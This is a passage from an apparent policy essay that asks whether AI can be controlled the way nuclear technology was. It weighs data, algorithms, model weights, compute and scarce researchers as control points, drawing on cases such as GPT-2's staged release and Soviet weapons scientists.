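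Greg Allen and Taniel Chan reached a similar view by comparing AI with earlier technologies. Their *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), a study for Harvard's Belfer Center, examined how the American government had managed nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology. Of the four, nuclear weapons had the highest costs and needed the most infrastructure. AI, by contrast, looked likely to have high potential for both civilian and military use, costs that varied but could be low, and development that outsiders would find hard to monitor. The comparison is useful because it offers four precedents instead of one. A government that can't treat AI like plutonium may still learn from how it handled aircraft, which were also valuable both commercially and militarily.

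AI's inputs were widely spread when these papers were written, though Joy exaggerated the difference from nuclear technology, since centrifuges have both civilian and military uses. Governments responded by inspecting the civilian nuclear industry. Widespread civilian use makes an input harder to control, because there are more people to check and more who will object, but it does not in itself make control impossible.

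Joy proposed that a ban becomes harder to verify in proportion to how hard it is to tell banned activities from legitimate ones. For his three technologies, inspectors would have to work in cyberspace as well as at physical sites, on an unprecedented scale. Companies would want to protect their secrets and individuals their privacy, so he thought the central problem was getting both to accept enough openness.

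His choice of model was less convincing. He wanted something like the verification regime for biological weapons, and praised the American decision to abandon such weapons unilaterally. But the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a very large secret programme for years after signing it. That history supports his worry about diffuse technologies better than it supports his remedy, which was to stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge altogether. He called this relinquishment. Because he considered knowledge the easiest input to copy, he thought people had to act before it existed.

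### Whether the work can be seen

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on machines that greatly exceed human abilities, Nick Bostrom thought that a project needing a lot of equipment, as brain emulation might, would be easier to detect than AI research that needed only a personal computer. He added that authorities could still watch the most capable researchers. Scherer made the same point about detection when he described AI research as "discreet", and both were right about theoretical work and small experiments.

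The premise that AI development leaves no visible signature depends entirely on the premises that small teams and ordinary hardware are enough. Nobody could see the AlexNet project because three people did it on two graphics cards. If the leading systems came to need large teams or thousands of processors, they would also need buildings, electricity and suppliers, which outsiders could see. Evidence against small teams or ordinary hardware is therefore also evidence against the premise that AI development leaves no signature.

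Scherer worked through this possibility in a passage that fits awkwardly with his discussion of garages and dorm rooms. Suppose that computing power proved crucial to more sophisticated AI. He took the human brain to perform about 10^18 operations per second. China's Tianhe-2, the fastest supercomputer in 2015, managed 3.386 × 10^16, and a typical laptop of 2012 about 5 × 10^10. On these figures the brain was about 30 times faster than Tianhe-2 and 20 million times faster than the laptop. (Scherer's own comparison, in round powers of ten, made both gaps larger.)

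The estimate for the brain is very uncertain, and Sotala and Yampolskiy had argued that a designed AI might need far less. But Scherer's inference doesn't depend much on the exact number. Governments, state-owned enterprises, large research institutions and big companies operated nearly all the leading supercomputers. He wrote that if strong AI needed such machines, national governments and large corporations might for many years be the only organisations able to build it. Regulators would then face conspicuous organisations like those that had built the nuclear industry.

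Scherer, who made the most thorough statement of the pessimistic case, also gave the condition under which that case would fail. He did not claim that the condition would be met, which was reasonable in 2016 because much important research still ran on modest equipment.

### Present inputs and future ones

Two of the premises rest on features of AI that seem likely to last: information is easy to copy, although its owners can keep it secret, and a technology as general as AI has mostly civilian uses. The claims about small teams, ordinary hardware and invisible work depended instead on how much computing the most capable systems needed in the early and middle 2010s. They would stay true only if that need grew slowly or if computing became cheap enough to offset the growth.

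Joy had expected recent advances in molecular electronics to keep Moore's law going for another thirty years, so that by 2030 manufacturers could produce machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. That is about twenty doublings, or one every eighteen months. On this view, the hardware for intelligent machines would eventually become a consumer product, whatever it cost at first.

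But cheaper computing spreads a capability only if the computing it requires does not grow faster than the amount a dollar buys. Suppose a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years, while the leading systems need twice as much every year. After six years a dollar buys 8 times as much, but a leading system needs 64 times as much, so its computing bill has risen eightfold. If the need doubles only every three years, the bill falls by half over the same period. The pessimists described conditions in a single year and mostly did not compare these two rates. By 2018, developers were very rapidly increasing the computing they used to train leading systems.

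The calculation also partly supports the pessimists. In both versions, reproducing the system that led at the start costs only an eighth as much six years later. Restricting hardware might keep small groups away from the newest systems but still let them catch up with older ones. The restrictions would then cause a delay, as controls on centrifuge parts did, and the value of that delay would depend on which systems were dangerous.

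Brundage and colleagues had partly guarded against this criticism by limiting their subject. They considered only technologies that existed, at least as early demonstrations, or were plausible within five years, and they left aside the consequences of AI that exceeds human ability at everything. Their statements about rapid spread therefore apply to the AI of 2018 and shortly afterwards. Readers who used them to show that no future AI could have a control point went further than the report did.

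### Hard to control, or impossible

None of these writers claimed that AI was impossible to control. Joy, the most pessimistic of them, called verification a difficult problem "but not an unsolvable one". Allen and Chan thought outright bans on military AI were unrealistic and recommended the more modest aim of managing it safely. Berglas came much closer to calling AI uncontrollable, having given up on restricting hardware and on preventing AGI by any other means.

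Scherer even proposed a new agency to certify AI systems as safe. Companies that made or operated certified systems would have limited liability for accidents. Those that did so without certification would be strictly liable, so a victim would not have to prove negligence. The scheme would not control AI's inputs. It relies on the incentives of companies that want to sell AI and have assets to lose, so it would do little about a secret laboratory or a developer who moved abroad. Scherer expected many firms to move if national rules became too intrusive, since so little of their work depended on a fixed site. He thought a comprehensive treaty was unlikely unless countries first built their own regulations or came to see AI as a global catastrophic risk.

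Whether control is possible depends on whom it is meant to stop and for how long. A restriction on code may fail against a government with a good intelligence service but stop a small criminal group. A restriction on hardware may work for only five years. If a control point had to work against everyone forever, fissile material would not qualify either, since North Korea obtained it despite inspections and Pakistan did so with copied centrifuge designs. The pessimists' evidence supports the conclusion that control of AI would be partial and expensive, which is weaker than the conclusion people often drew from it. It leaves open which input would give the most control for the money.

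The *Malicious Use* report raised this question in an appendix, although few of its general claims suggested that it would. Brundage and colleagues noted that governments already monitored fissile materials and chemical plants, and offered computing hardware as the obvious example of an AI input that could be monitored in the same way. Researchers had surveyed the world's computing resources before, but no major public effort was under way, and the best information was probably a commercial or state secret. A public or semi-public database could show who was likely to have strong offensive and defensive capabilities, and would be useful if governments later wanted enforceable limits on how people used the hardware.

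They left open whether any of this would work. They asked how feasible global monitoring would be, and whether it should include games consoles, which made up a large share of the world's computing power but played little part in AI. They also asked whether publishing the figures would encourage countries to race for the most computing power, and whether another input would be easier to monitor. The consoles illustrate the difficulty. An inspector of nuclear material can ignore most of the world's metal, but in 2018 nobody had drawn a line between the chips that mattered for AI and the rest.

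Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Oxford, treated the matter as unsettled in *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018). Its many questions included how much compute, talent, data and money each contribute to progress in AI, and how countries could verify an agreement to limit that progress. Dafoe and Greg Allen had both contributed to the *Malicious Use* report. The similar judgements of 2017 and 2018 came from overlapping groups of people, so they should not count as independent findings. The same small community was the first to look systematically for exceptions.

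### Maas's reply from nuclear history

Matthijs Maas, a doctoral researcher in Copenhagen, disputed the inference that AI would inevitably spread because its inputs were diffuse. Much of the debate about military AI rested on the assumptions that arms races were inevitable and that states would ignore any proposal that conflicted with their interests. In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, Maas (2019) tested such assumptions against the history of nuclear weapons. He had been collecting comments on his argument since a 2016 conference in Cambridge, so he developed it at the same time as others were developing the pessimistic case.

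He drew three lessons. The first is that norms can slow or counter a weapon's spread once countries build those norms into institutions. On this account, a government may decline a weapon it could build, because treaties, alliances and its own officials have made acquiring one damaging or shameful. The second is that organised communities of experts can initiate arms control. American specialists, for example, helped develop the thinking behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences against each other's missiles.

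The third, less encouraging lesson is that complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly will sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw, which the sociologist Charles Perrow called "normal accidents". Maas argued that many military uses of AI would remain prone to such accidents, so promises of "meaningful human control" over weapons were largely inadequate. Even states that kept an agreement to limit AI could therefore suffer a disaster with the systems they retained.

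Kemp's examples of Italy and Sweden fit the first lesson, but nuclear norms never operated alone. Inspectors gave them some force, because a state considering cheating knew that others might find out. An agreement on AI would lack that support unless someone found a way to check compliance.

Maas was also writing about states and their armed forces, whereas Joy most feared individuals and small groups. Norms among governments do not directly bind people who reject them. If Joy was right that such people could do the work themselves, even governments that agreed on every point would need a way to stop them.

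## Data, algorithms and trained models as candidates

To stop people who reject every agreement, a controller has to withhold something they need. Three of the candidates are information: the data an AI system learns from, the algorithms that determine how it learns, and the trained model that results. A trained model is the product of training rather than an input to it, but anyone who obtains one no longer needs the inputs.

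### Why copies are hard to control

Information has a basic disadvantage as a control point, because copying it costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. Economists call such goods non-rival, since one person's use does not reduce anyone else's.

Material accountancy works only for goods that are not like this. A nuclear inspector calculates

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

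If someone steals 8 kg of plutonium, an inventory should show about 8 kg missing, allowing for measurement error. An inventory can't detect the copying of a file, because the original is still there, though computer logs may contain traces of the theft. The owner also can't be sure of regaining sole possession of the information, because a thief who returns one copy may have kept another.

Information can be excludable as long as everyone who has it keeps it secret, but a single leak can end that secrecy permanently. Suppose ten laboratories hold the same file and each has a 5% chance per year of leaking it. The chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, in the first year, and about 92% over five years. After a public leak, anyone can have the file. Thieves who emptied one of ten uranium vaults would have only the contents of that vault.

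### Data and the comparison with oil

Around 2020 many commentators called data "the new oil". Kai-Fu Lee, who wrote *AI Superpowers*, added that China was the new Saudi Arabia. China had 1.4 billion people, extensive surveillance and access to private companies' records. Ryseff (2020) made a strong version of the claim in *The United States Can Only Achieve AI Dominance with Its Allies*, arguing that data had replaced elite researchers and faster computers as the key to using AI well. If this were right, a country with a lot of data might be able to withhold it from others, as oil producers have withheld oil.

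Husanjot Chahal, Ryan Fedasiuk and Carrick Flynn responded to the comparison of data to oil in *Messier than Oil* (2020), a paper for CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University. They argued that the total amount of raw data China and the United States each produced could not show which country had a data advantage in military AI. The data that matters is specific to an application and has been stored digitally, cleaned, labelled and prepared for training. The country that prepares such data first gains an advantage only in that application. Commercial data helps little with military operations because the conditions are too different. Footage from cars in city traffic, for example, would be of little use for training a vehicle to cross a shelled field.

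Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, preferred to think of data as mineral ore, according to War on the Rocks. This is closer to the nuclear case, where ore is of little use until it is refined. But enriched uranium is scarce because enrichment is physically difficult and each additional kilogram takes more work, whereas a cleaned and labelled dataset can be copied without repeating the work of preparing it.

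*Messier than Oil* dealt with national advantage rather than control, but its argument also counts against data as a control point. Every builder of a nuclear weapon needs one of the same two materials, but if each AI application needs different data, no single dataset is essential to all of them. A government can guard particular collections, such as military sensor recordings, which may hold back particular weapons but would not hold back AI in general.

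Task-specific data was also becoming less important in language modelling. OpenAI trained its text generator GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, according to its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). GPT-2 then predicted text from news, books and Wikipedia better than models trained specifically on those kinds of text. This weakens the claim that useful data is always specific to its task, but it doesn't make data easier to control. OpenAI took the text from public web pages linked on the discussion site Reddit, and anyone else could do the same.

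### Computing power in place of data

A developer who lacks data can sometimes use more compute instead. Hwang's *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) described three methods for doing this.

In simulation learning, a system trains in a virtual world. A simulated robot arm can learn to grasp by picking up thousands of virtual objects, and engineers then transfer what it learned to a real arm. They avoid having to fill a warehouse with objects or put months of wear on the machine, but they need enough processors to run the simulation.

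In self-play, a system generates its own training examples by playing against itself. DeepMind's earlier Go programs had learned partly from records of human games, but its AlphaZero reached champion level at Go, chess and shogi without any.

Meta-learning is less direct. It uses a program to design the architecture of a learning system, which engineers normally do by hand. A better architecture may reach the same performance with fewer examples, but finding it takes extra compute because the search is itself a training process.

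None of the three methods makes data unnecessary for every purpose. Simulation works only if the virtual world is realistic enough, so Hwang expected it to help more with robots than with ecosystems or crowd behaviour. Self-play suits tasks in which competition between two agents generates the right experience. Where the methods do work, an embargo on data would mainly raise the builder's computing bill.

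Hwang noted that researchers were also working on methods that might reduce the need for compute, such as systems that learn from very few examples or carry knowledge from one task to another. He thought that worries about access to hardware could speed up this work. Compute may therefore be a better control point than data, but not a permanent one.

### The AI triad

Ben Buchanan, a CSET scholar who later worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, gave policymakers a simple way to compare the inputs to AI. In *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (CSET, 2020), he summed up modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." The triad is data, algorithms and computing power. Computer scientists had long divided the subject this way, and Buchanan argued that officials should too.

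His example was GPT-3, a later and much larger text generator from OpenAI. Its engineers collected almost a trillion words and filtered them to about 540 gigabytes of text. Their algorithm ran for days on high-performance computers, adjusting 175 billion numbers until GPT-3 could predict the likely next word.

In *Export Control Reform Implementation*, his July testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Buchanan (2019) had already used the triad to compare possible export controls. Companies already had reasons to guard their data, and he thought classification and contracts would work better than export rules for sensitive data. Researchers usually posted new algorithms online, and he said government efforts to control the export of code were "usually futile". Computers were physical products and so "easier to manage". He thought any useful controls would probably fall on hardware, especially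 the machines that make AI chips, and would need the cooperation of allies. Hwang had called hardware a "tangible point of control" a year earlier.

In an article for Foreign Affairs, Buchanan complained that policymakers paid enormous attention to data and algorithms while treating compute as a boring commodity. In a late 2025 interview (Schneider, *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*), he said that events had confirmed his view of compute's central role in AI. He was judging his own prediction, and an input's importance does not show that it can be restricted.

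### Why published methods resist control

A government has no practical way to withdraw a method once a researcher has published it. Flynn, who co-wrote *Messier than Oil*, observed that many of the core algorithms in AI software were decades old. Flynn's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) compared the free software libraries built on them to a machinist's shop, where people make specialised tools. Companies gave these libraries away because outside programmers improved them without pay, new employees arrived already knowing how to use them, and the company could sell related products. These companies wanted as many people as possible to have copies, unlike firms that sell expensive software and try to prevent piracy.

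A law against exporting algorithms would also have to define "algorithm". In a letter to the US Commerce Department, CSET's director, Jason Matheny (2019), called it impractical to list all the principles, architectures, datasets and other parts of AI that are not hardware. He expected a vague rule to harm careful people most, since they would share less than the law allowed while unscrupulous people exploited the ambiguity. Uranium does not pose this problem, because regulators can measure its enrichment to determine which rules apply.

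Matheny and Flynn also thought broad controls would hurt the country that imposed them. More than half of Silicon Valley's technology workers were immigrants, and rules about what they could work on or discuss might drive many of them away. Small companies would find compliance hardest.

Both accepted narrow controls on software for particular uses, such as censorship or surveillance. The American government tried such a control in January 2020, when it began requiring companies to get a licence to export certain AI software for satellite imagery (Bown 2020). A rule like this is more likely to work because sellers, who want to be paid for each copy, have their own reasons to prevent leaks.

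Most of the evidence against controlling algorithms comes from cases where the people who had the code wanted to share it. A company that stops publishing can keep a new method secret for a while. OpenAI said in 2018 that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published. This secrecy protects a company's lead, but it gives an outside authority little to inspect, and competitors may discover the same method independently.

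### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

The release of GPT-2 was a test of whether a developer could withhold a trained model after describing how it worked. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced the model but published only a small version, withholding the training code, the dataset and the full model's weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model without training it. The full GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion weights, which take up about 6 gigabytes at four bytes each and fit on a cheap memory stick.

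OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages in bulk. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that other researchers could reproduce the work. It said it wanted to limit how many organisations could do so at first, and to give researchers time to discuss the consequences. In May it adopted a "staged release", publishing larger versions one at a time and sharing the largest privately with selected partners.

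| Date in 2019 | Largest GPT-2 available to everyone | What other groups had done |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | OpenAI expected that some could reproduce the full model |
| May | 355 million | The University of Washington and the Allen Institute had built a similar model, Grover, and withheld its large versions |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion weights |
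| November | 1.5 billion | Two students at Brown University had published their own full-size version |

One of the early replicators was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he wrote that he had reproduced the full model and would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. OpenAI reported that nobody had publicly released a full-size model as of August, and took this as a sign that coordination was difficult but possible.

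Between August and November, before OpenAI released the full-size model itself, two master's students who had never worked on language models published a replica. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain that they adapted the code for Grover and rebuilt the dataset by collecting web pages linked on Reddit, as OpenAI had. On most tests their model predicted text about as well as the original. They estimated that training cost about $50,000 in rented computing. They argued that publishing the weights was reasonable because so many others could replicate the model, and because such models were then the best tools for detecting machine-written text.

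OpenAI released the full model on 5 November (The Next Web, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release*, 2019). It reported no strong evidence of misuse so far and acknowledged that "motivated actors can replicate language models without model release". Readers in a survey had rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, only slightly higher than the 6.72 they gave the version already available.

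OpenAI had aimed for a delay and got one of six to nine months. The episode mainly shows that nobody can withhold a model for long when retraining is cheap, though it is often taken as proof that nobody can withhold one at all. OpenAI had described its method and the source of its data, so the imitators mainly lacked compute. Both the Munich student and the Brown group got it free from the same Google research programme. Google could have refused, but anyone with $50,000 could have rented the machines instead. If the training had cost $50 million, very few could have gone ahead.

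The price of repeating this work has since fallen sharply. By May 2024, a programmer could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20 on a server with eight Nvidia chips (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). The full model has about twelve times as many weights, so training it on the same amount of text would cost roughly $250 at that rate. The comparison with the Brown figure is loose because the two runs differed in other ways, but better methods and hardware had plainly removed most of the cost barrier.

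### How weights get around a limit on training compute

Suppose a government could stop everyone except a few licensed companies from assembling enough chips to train an advanced model. If one of those companies published its model's weights, or a thief copied them, people without enough chips would have the model anyway.

Running a model takes far less arithmetic than training it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, and running takes two per weight for every token processed. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the figure Willison quotes, so training it took about 3 × 10^23 operations. Writing a thousand tokens takes about 3.5 × 10^14, which means the training took as much arithmetic as writing about 900 million answers of that length.

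Limiting access to chips still has some effect after a model leaks. A large model needs several expensive processors just to hold its weights in memory, and a company serving millions of customers needs thousands. But a small group with one purpose may need very few processors, and it can adapt the model cheaply by training it a little further. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, working with OpenAI, adapted GPT-2 this way to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

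Stolen model weights have no close parallel in nuclear history. A thief who steals a weapon design skips some of the easier work but still has to produce the uranium or plutonium. Stolen weights are more like stolen plutonium, because they already contain the result of the expensive step, training. But plutonium is heavy and radioactive, and its owner can discover a theft by weighing what is left. A thief who takes enough plutonium for one bomb also can't turn it into enough for a thousand, whereas weights can be copied as easily as a weapon design.

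In one respect, a leak of weights does less damage than the comparison with fissile material suggests. The thief has a finished model but not necessarily the ability to build a better one, and the leading developers will soon have better models. This limits the thief's advantage in a race between companies or countries. It is less reassuring if the stolen model can already help someone cause serious harm, since newer models elsewhere don't make it less capable.

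Owners have more reason to protect weights than published algorithms. Flynn pointed out that the developer of a finished, specialised system makes money by selling access to it and so wants to limit copying. Providing access online, as Brundage and colleagues had suggested, lets the developer do both. Controls on weights and chips also support each other, because each achieves little if outsiders can get around it. They can get around secrecy by cheaply retraining the model, as was possible with GPT-2, and around chip restrictions by downloading a trained model.

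Many developers now publish their weights deliberately. The gap between the best open and closed models is how long the public waits for a downloadable model comparable to the leading systems. It does not measure how long a group without chips would need to build one, because the developers of the strongest open models have large amounts of compute themselves. A limit on training compute that also stopped those developers would probably widen the gap. If they remained free to train and publish, people elsewhere could still obtain a comparable model once the open developers caught up.

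## Scarce researchers as a possible control point

Developers of open models need both chips and people who know how to train models, and around 2017 the people seemed scarcer. That October, the New York Times reporter Cade Metz wrote that AI specialists, including some fresh from their doctorates, could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year or more in salary and shares. He cited an estimate that fewer than 10,000 people in the world had the skills for serious AI research. MIT Technology Review's *AI experts' salaries are topping $1 million* reported that OpenAI, then a nonprofit, paid one researcher over $1.9 million in 2016. OpenAI spent $11 million in its first year, including more than $7 million on salaries and benefits.

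High pay for AI specialists shows that employers wanted more of them than they could find, but not that anyone could stop a specialist from working for a particular company or country. Such control seems an obvious way to restrict what a laboratory can build if the laboratory spends almost two-thirds of its money on staff. If only 10,000 people can do the work, a government could in principle list them by name.

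### How many people could do the work

The estimate of fewer than 10,000 came from Element AI, a Montreal start-up that built AI systems for other businesses. According to IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* (2018), the company had searched for people active at academic AI conferences over the previous seven years. In February 2018 it published a new count, based on LinkedIn profiles that showed a doctorate earned since 2015, suitable programming skills and terms such as "deep learning".

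Tencent, a Chinese internet company, published a much larger estimate in December 2017, and the AI firm Diffbot published another a year later.

| Estimate | Whom it covered | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Element AI, 2018, narrowest | Researchers publishing and presenting at the cutting edge | About 5,000 |
| Element AI, 2017 | People active at AI conferences in the previous seven years | Fewer than 10,000 |
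| Element AI, 2018, main figure | LinkedIn users with a doctorate since 2015 and the right skills | About 22,000 |
| Element AI, 2018, broadest | The same, with a doctorate from any year | At most 90,000 |
| Tencent, 2017 | Researchers and industry practitioners | 200,000 to 300,000 |
| Diffbot, 2018 | People skilled in machine learning | Over 700,000 |

Most of the disagreement is about whom to count. Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold (2019), in *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce*, a CSET paper, observed that Tencent and Diffbot seemed to include people with only basic skills in machine learning, or even just programming. Element AI sought to count those who could contribute to cutting-edge progress. Tencent also gave a much smaller figure in its report, picked out by Chen in the South China Morning Post, of fewer than 1,000 people who were thought capable of steering the direction of AI research.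 The Verge, in a passage quoted by Slashdot's *Tencent Says There Are Only 300,000 AI Engineers Worldwide*, considered Tencent's numbers speculative and noted that the company gave little detail about its method.

The data sources also had gaps. LinkedIn has few users in China, and Diffbot's software covered the Chinese internet poorly. Conference papers miss people in industry, who have less reason to publish. Zwetsloot and colleagues knew of no credible estimate of China's AI workforce, a serious problem for anyone hoping to use talent to restrain China. Element AI also had a commercial reason to make experts look rare, since customers who could not hire their own would need its services. Its chief executive, Jean-François Gagné, replied that the shortage was real and was slowing the company's growth.

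According to VentureBeat (2019), Gagné's next report, a year later, found over 36,000 self-reported AI professionals on LinkedIn, up 66% in a year. The number of people publishing at leading AI conferences rose by only 19%, to 22,400. Some of the growth on LinkedIn may therefore have come from people changing how they described themselves because the label attracted high pay.

MacroPolo, a research team at the Paulson Institute, avoided relying on researchers' descriptions of themselves by studying people with papers at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. It drew a random sample of 175 of the 1,428 papers accepted for the 2019 conference and traced the education and employers of the sample's 675 authors. It used the country of each author's first degree as a rough guide to origin. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) reported that nearly 60% of these researchers worked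 at American institutions and about 11% at Chinese ones, although nearly a third had taken their first degree in China.

MacroPolo measured where talent was and how it moved, so it gave no world total. Scaling its sample up to all the accepted papers gives about 5,500 authorships in 2019. The same calculation for 2022, using the sample of 186 papers and 867 authors in MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, gives about 12,400. The number of different people is smaller because some wrote several papers. The "top tier" more than doubled in three years mainly because the conference accepted more papers.

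MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) describes talent as one of the most clearly quantifiable inputs to AI. That is fair for comparing countries, but an inspector trying to control AI would also need to know how many researchers it takes to make a dangerous system possible. Only three people built AlexNet, and nobody had worked out an equivalent for researchers of the "significant quantity" that nuclear inspectors use for fissile material.

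### Watching the leading researchers

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that authorities could watch capable researchers, and that the surveillance needed would depend on their goal. In a passage reproduced in Carrigan's (2023) *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, he argued that following the leading project might require watching only the few projects with the most resources. Preventing all unauthorised work would require far more surveillance, since many small groups and individuals could make some progress. Even so, he thought it "would not be too difficult" to identify most of the capable people with a serious, long-standing interest in artificial general intelligence.

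He expected intelligence agencies to begin such monitoring once prestigious scientists commonly believed superintelligence might be close. Governments might then nationalise a promising project or outlaw civilian work in sensitive areas. Carrigan finds this politically naive, in part because it assumes that technology companies are not already tied to national security. This objection bears more on who would do the monitoring than on whether it is possible. A government that depends on a company for military technology may know a good deal about the company's researchers and still be reluctant to restrain them.

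Monitoring people also works best before they have a reason to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. The silence was noticeable because fission researchers had been few and had published freely until then. An agency watching AI researchers could notice when well-known people stopped publishing, but many industry researchers already published little, and the agency would not know to watch newcomers who had never published.

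### Attracting researchers and denying them to others

Most writing on AI talent before 2023 was about how a country, usually the United States, could get more of it. A control point requires a way to keep talent from others. The two aims overlap when settling in one country makes a researcher unavailable to another, and American policy had that effect on a large scale. Zwetsloot and colleagues reported that around 80% of people who earned doctorates in AI-related fields in the United States stayed there. For students from China and India, the rate was about 85%, both five and ten years after graduation. According to a later CSET figure, reported in the New York Times and repeated by CSET, nine in ten Chinese citizens with American AI doctorates stayed for at least five years.

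Zwetsloot and colleagues quote an editor at China Daily USA who thought that more American work visas would be a "huge challenge" for China, which was trying to attract and keep the same people. In 2019, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommended that the American government grant visas to foreign students who committed to working in the United States for ten years, for any employer. The proposal was meant to strengthen the American workforce, but it would also have kept those people away from foreign laboratories for a decade.

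Visa bans look more like export controls, but they tend to backfire, because researchers expelled to keep their skills from a rival country may well take those skills there. MacroPolo calculated that if the United States expelled every top-tier researcher who had come from China and they all went home, it would lose 29% of its top-tier researchers. The American share of the world's top-tier researchers would fall from about 59% to 42%, and the Chinese share would rise from 11% to 28%. This is an upper limit, because MacroPolo assumed that nobody would choose Canada or Britain instead.

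Zwetsloot and colleagues argued that if companies could not bring foreign researchers to the United States, they would move work abroad, where it would be harder to protect. Facebook, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Intel had already opened AI centres in other countries to recruit local talent. Zwetsloot and colleagues therefore recommended investment screening, better information security and prosecution of industrial espionage, with visa restrictions on whole nationalities only as a last resort.

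In June 2020 the American government began refusing visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that supported the Chinese military's use of civilian technology. Zwetsloot and two CSET colleagues estimated in 2021 that this could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 graduate students a year. Those students could still study in China or a third country, so the measure was more likely to delay their training than to prevent it.

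A government can also restrict what its own citizens do abroad. American law has long required them to get permission before helping to produce nuclear material in another country, and in October 2022 the government made a comparable rule for work on advanced chips in China. An equivalent for AI would have to define which work it covers. Matheny raised the same difficulty about export rules for algorithms, and it is worse here because the rule would cover conversations and teaching as well as code.

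### Researchers who refuse

Researchers can withhold their labour without any government telling them to. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, surveyed six years of campaigns by AI researchers and engineers to influence employers, colleagues and governments. He attributed their successes to a shared culture and to the bargaining power that came from high demand for scarce talent. In the best-known case, Google employees pressed the company in 2018 to withdraw from Project Maven, an American military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let its contract expire.

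Scarcity gives researchers leverage when they threaten to leave, because their employer can't easily replace them. But a company's withdrawal doesn't end a project if another company will take it on. The Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors after Google withdrew. Refusal can control a project only if nearly everyone with the necessary skills joins in, or if those who don't join lack something the project needs and the others have.

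Belfield considered both the researchers' shared culture and their bargaining power uncertain. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action (2025)* cites some evidence that large AI companies have since taken on more military work with less resistance from their staff. A larger workforce would weaken the researchers' bargaining power, and rivalry with China may have weakened the culture, since some employees now regard military work as a duty. Researchers would also rely on their own judgement of what is dangerous when deciding whether to refuse work, so a government that wanted to stop a particular system could not count on them to agree.

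### Soviet weapon scientists and tacit knowledge

Governments have also tried to control nuclear expertise. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its weapons scientists lost much of their income, and Western officials feared that countries such as Iran and North Korea would hire them. In late 1992 Russian authorities stopped a group of missile specialists leaving for North Korea from a Moscow airport. The same year, the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to create the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which from 1994 paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. The US Department of Energy ran programmes with similar aims.

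Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Syria or Iran, and those with Western grants were less willing to go. This is encouraging, though survey answers are weak evidence of what people would do when offered a job. The programmes also had trouble reaching weapons scientists. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits American federal spending, examined 97 of the Energy Department's projects and found that more than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists paid through them claimed no weapons experience.

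The Soviet programmes could compete with foreign employers because the scientists were poor. Paying 10,000 AI specialists $400,000 each not to work for a rival would cost $4 billion a year. A large government could afford that, but the payments would draw more people into the field and give every specialist a reason to appear willing to work for the rival.

The case for controlling nuclear expertise rests on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire through practice and can't fully write down. The best-known account is *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, which draws on interviews with weapon designers and the history of national programmes. Designers told them that calculations alone never settled whether a weapon would work, and that judging this took years of experience with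 real tests. The Soviet Union had detailed information from spies and Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, yet each still needed years to build its first bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that nuclear weapons could be partly "uninvented" if designers stopped practising and trained no successors, because later generations would then have to reinvent much of the craft.

Livermore's experiment of the 1960s suggests that newcomers can design a nuclear device, but the participants never had to build one, and much of the tacit knowledge lies in manufacture. Khan's career shows how valuable someone with some of that knowledge can be, because he knew Urenco's plant and suppliers as well as its designs.

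AI research also relies on tacit knowledge, such as how to keep a large training run stable and which published ideas are worth trying. It is unclear how much this knowledge protects a leading company. The Brown University students who reproduced GPT-2 had no experience with language models. However, GPT-2 was small, and practical skill probably matters more when a failed run wastes months of work on thousands of chips. AI researchers can also practise more easily than weapon designers, because they can run many small experiments in a week and see the results at once, while weapon designers need a nuclear explosion for each nuclear test.

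### How quickly the supply can grow

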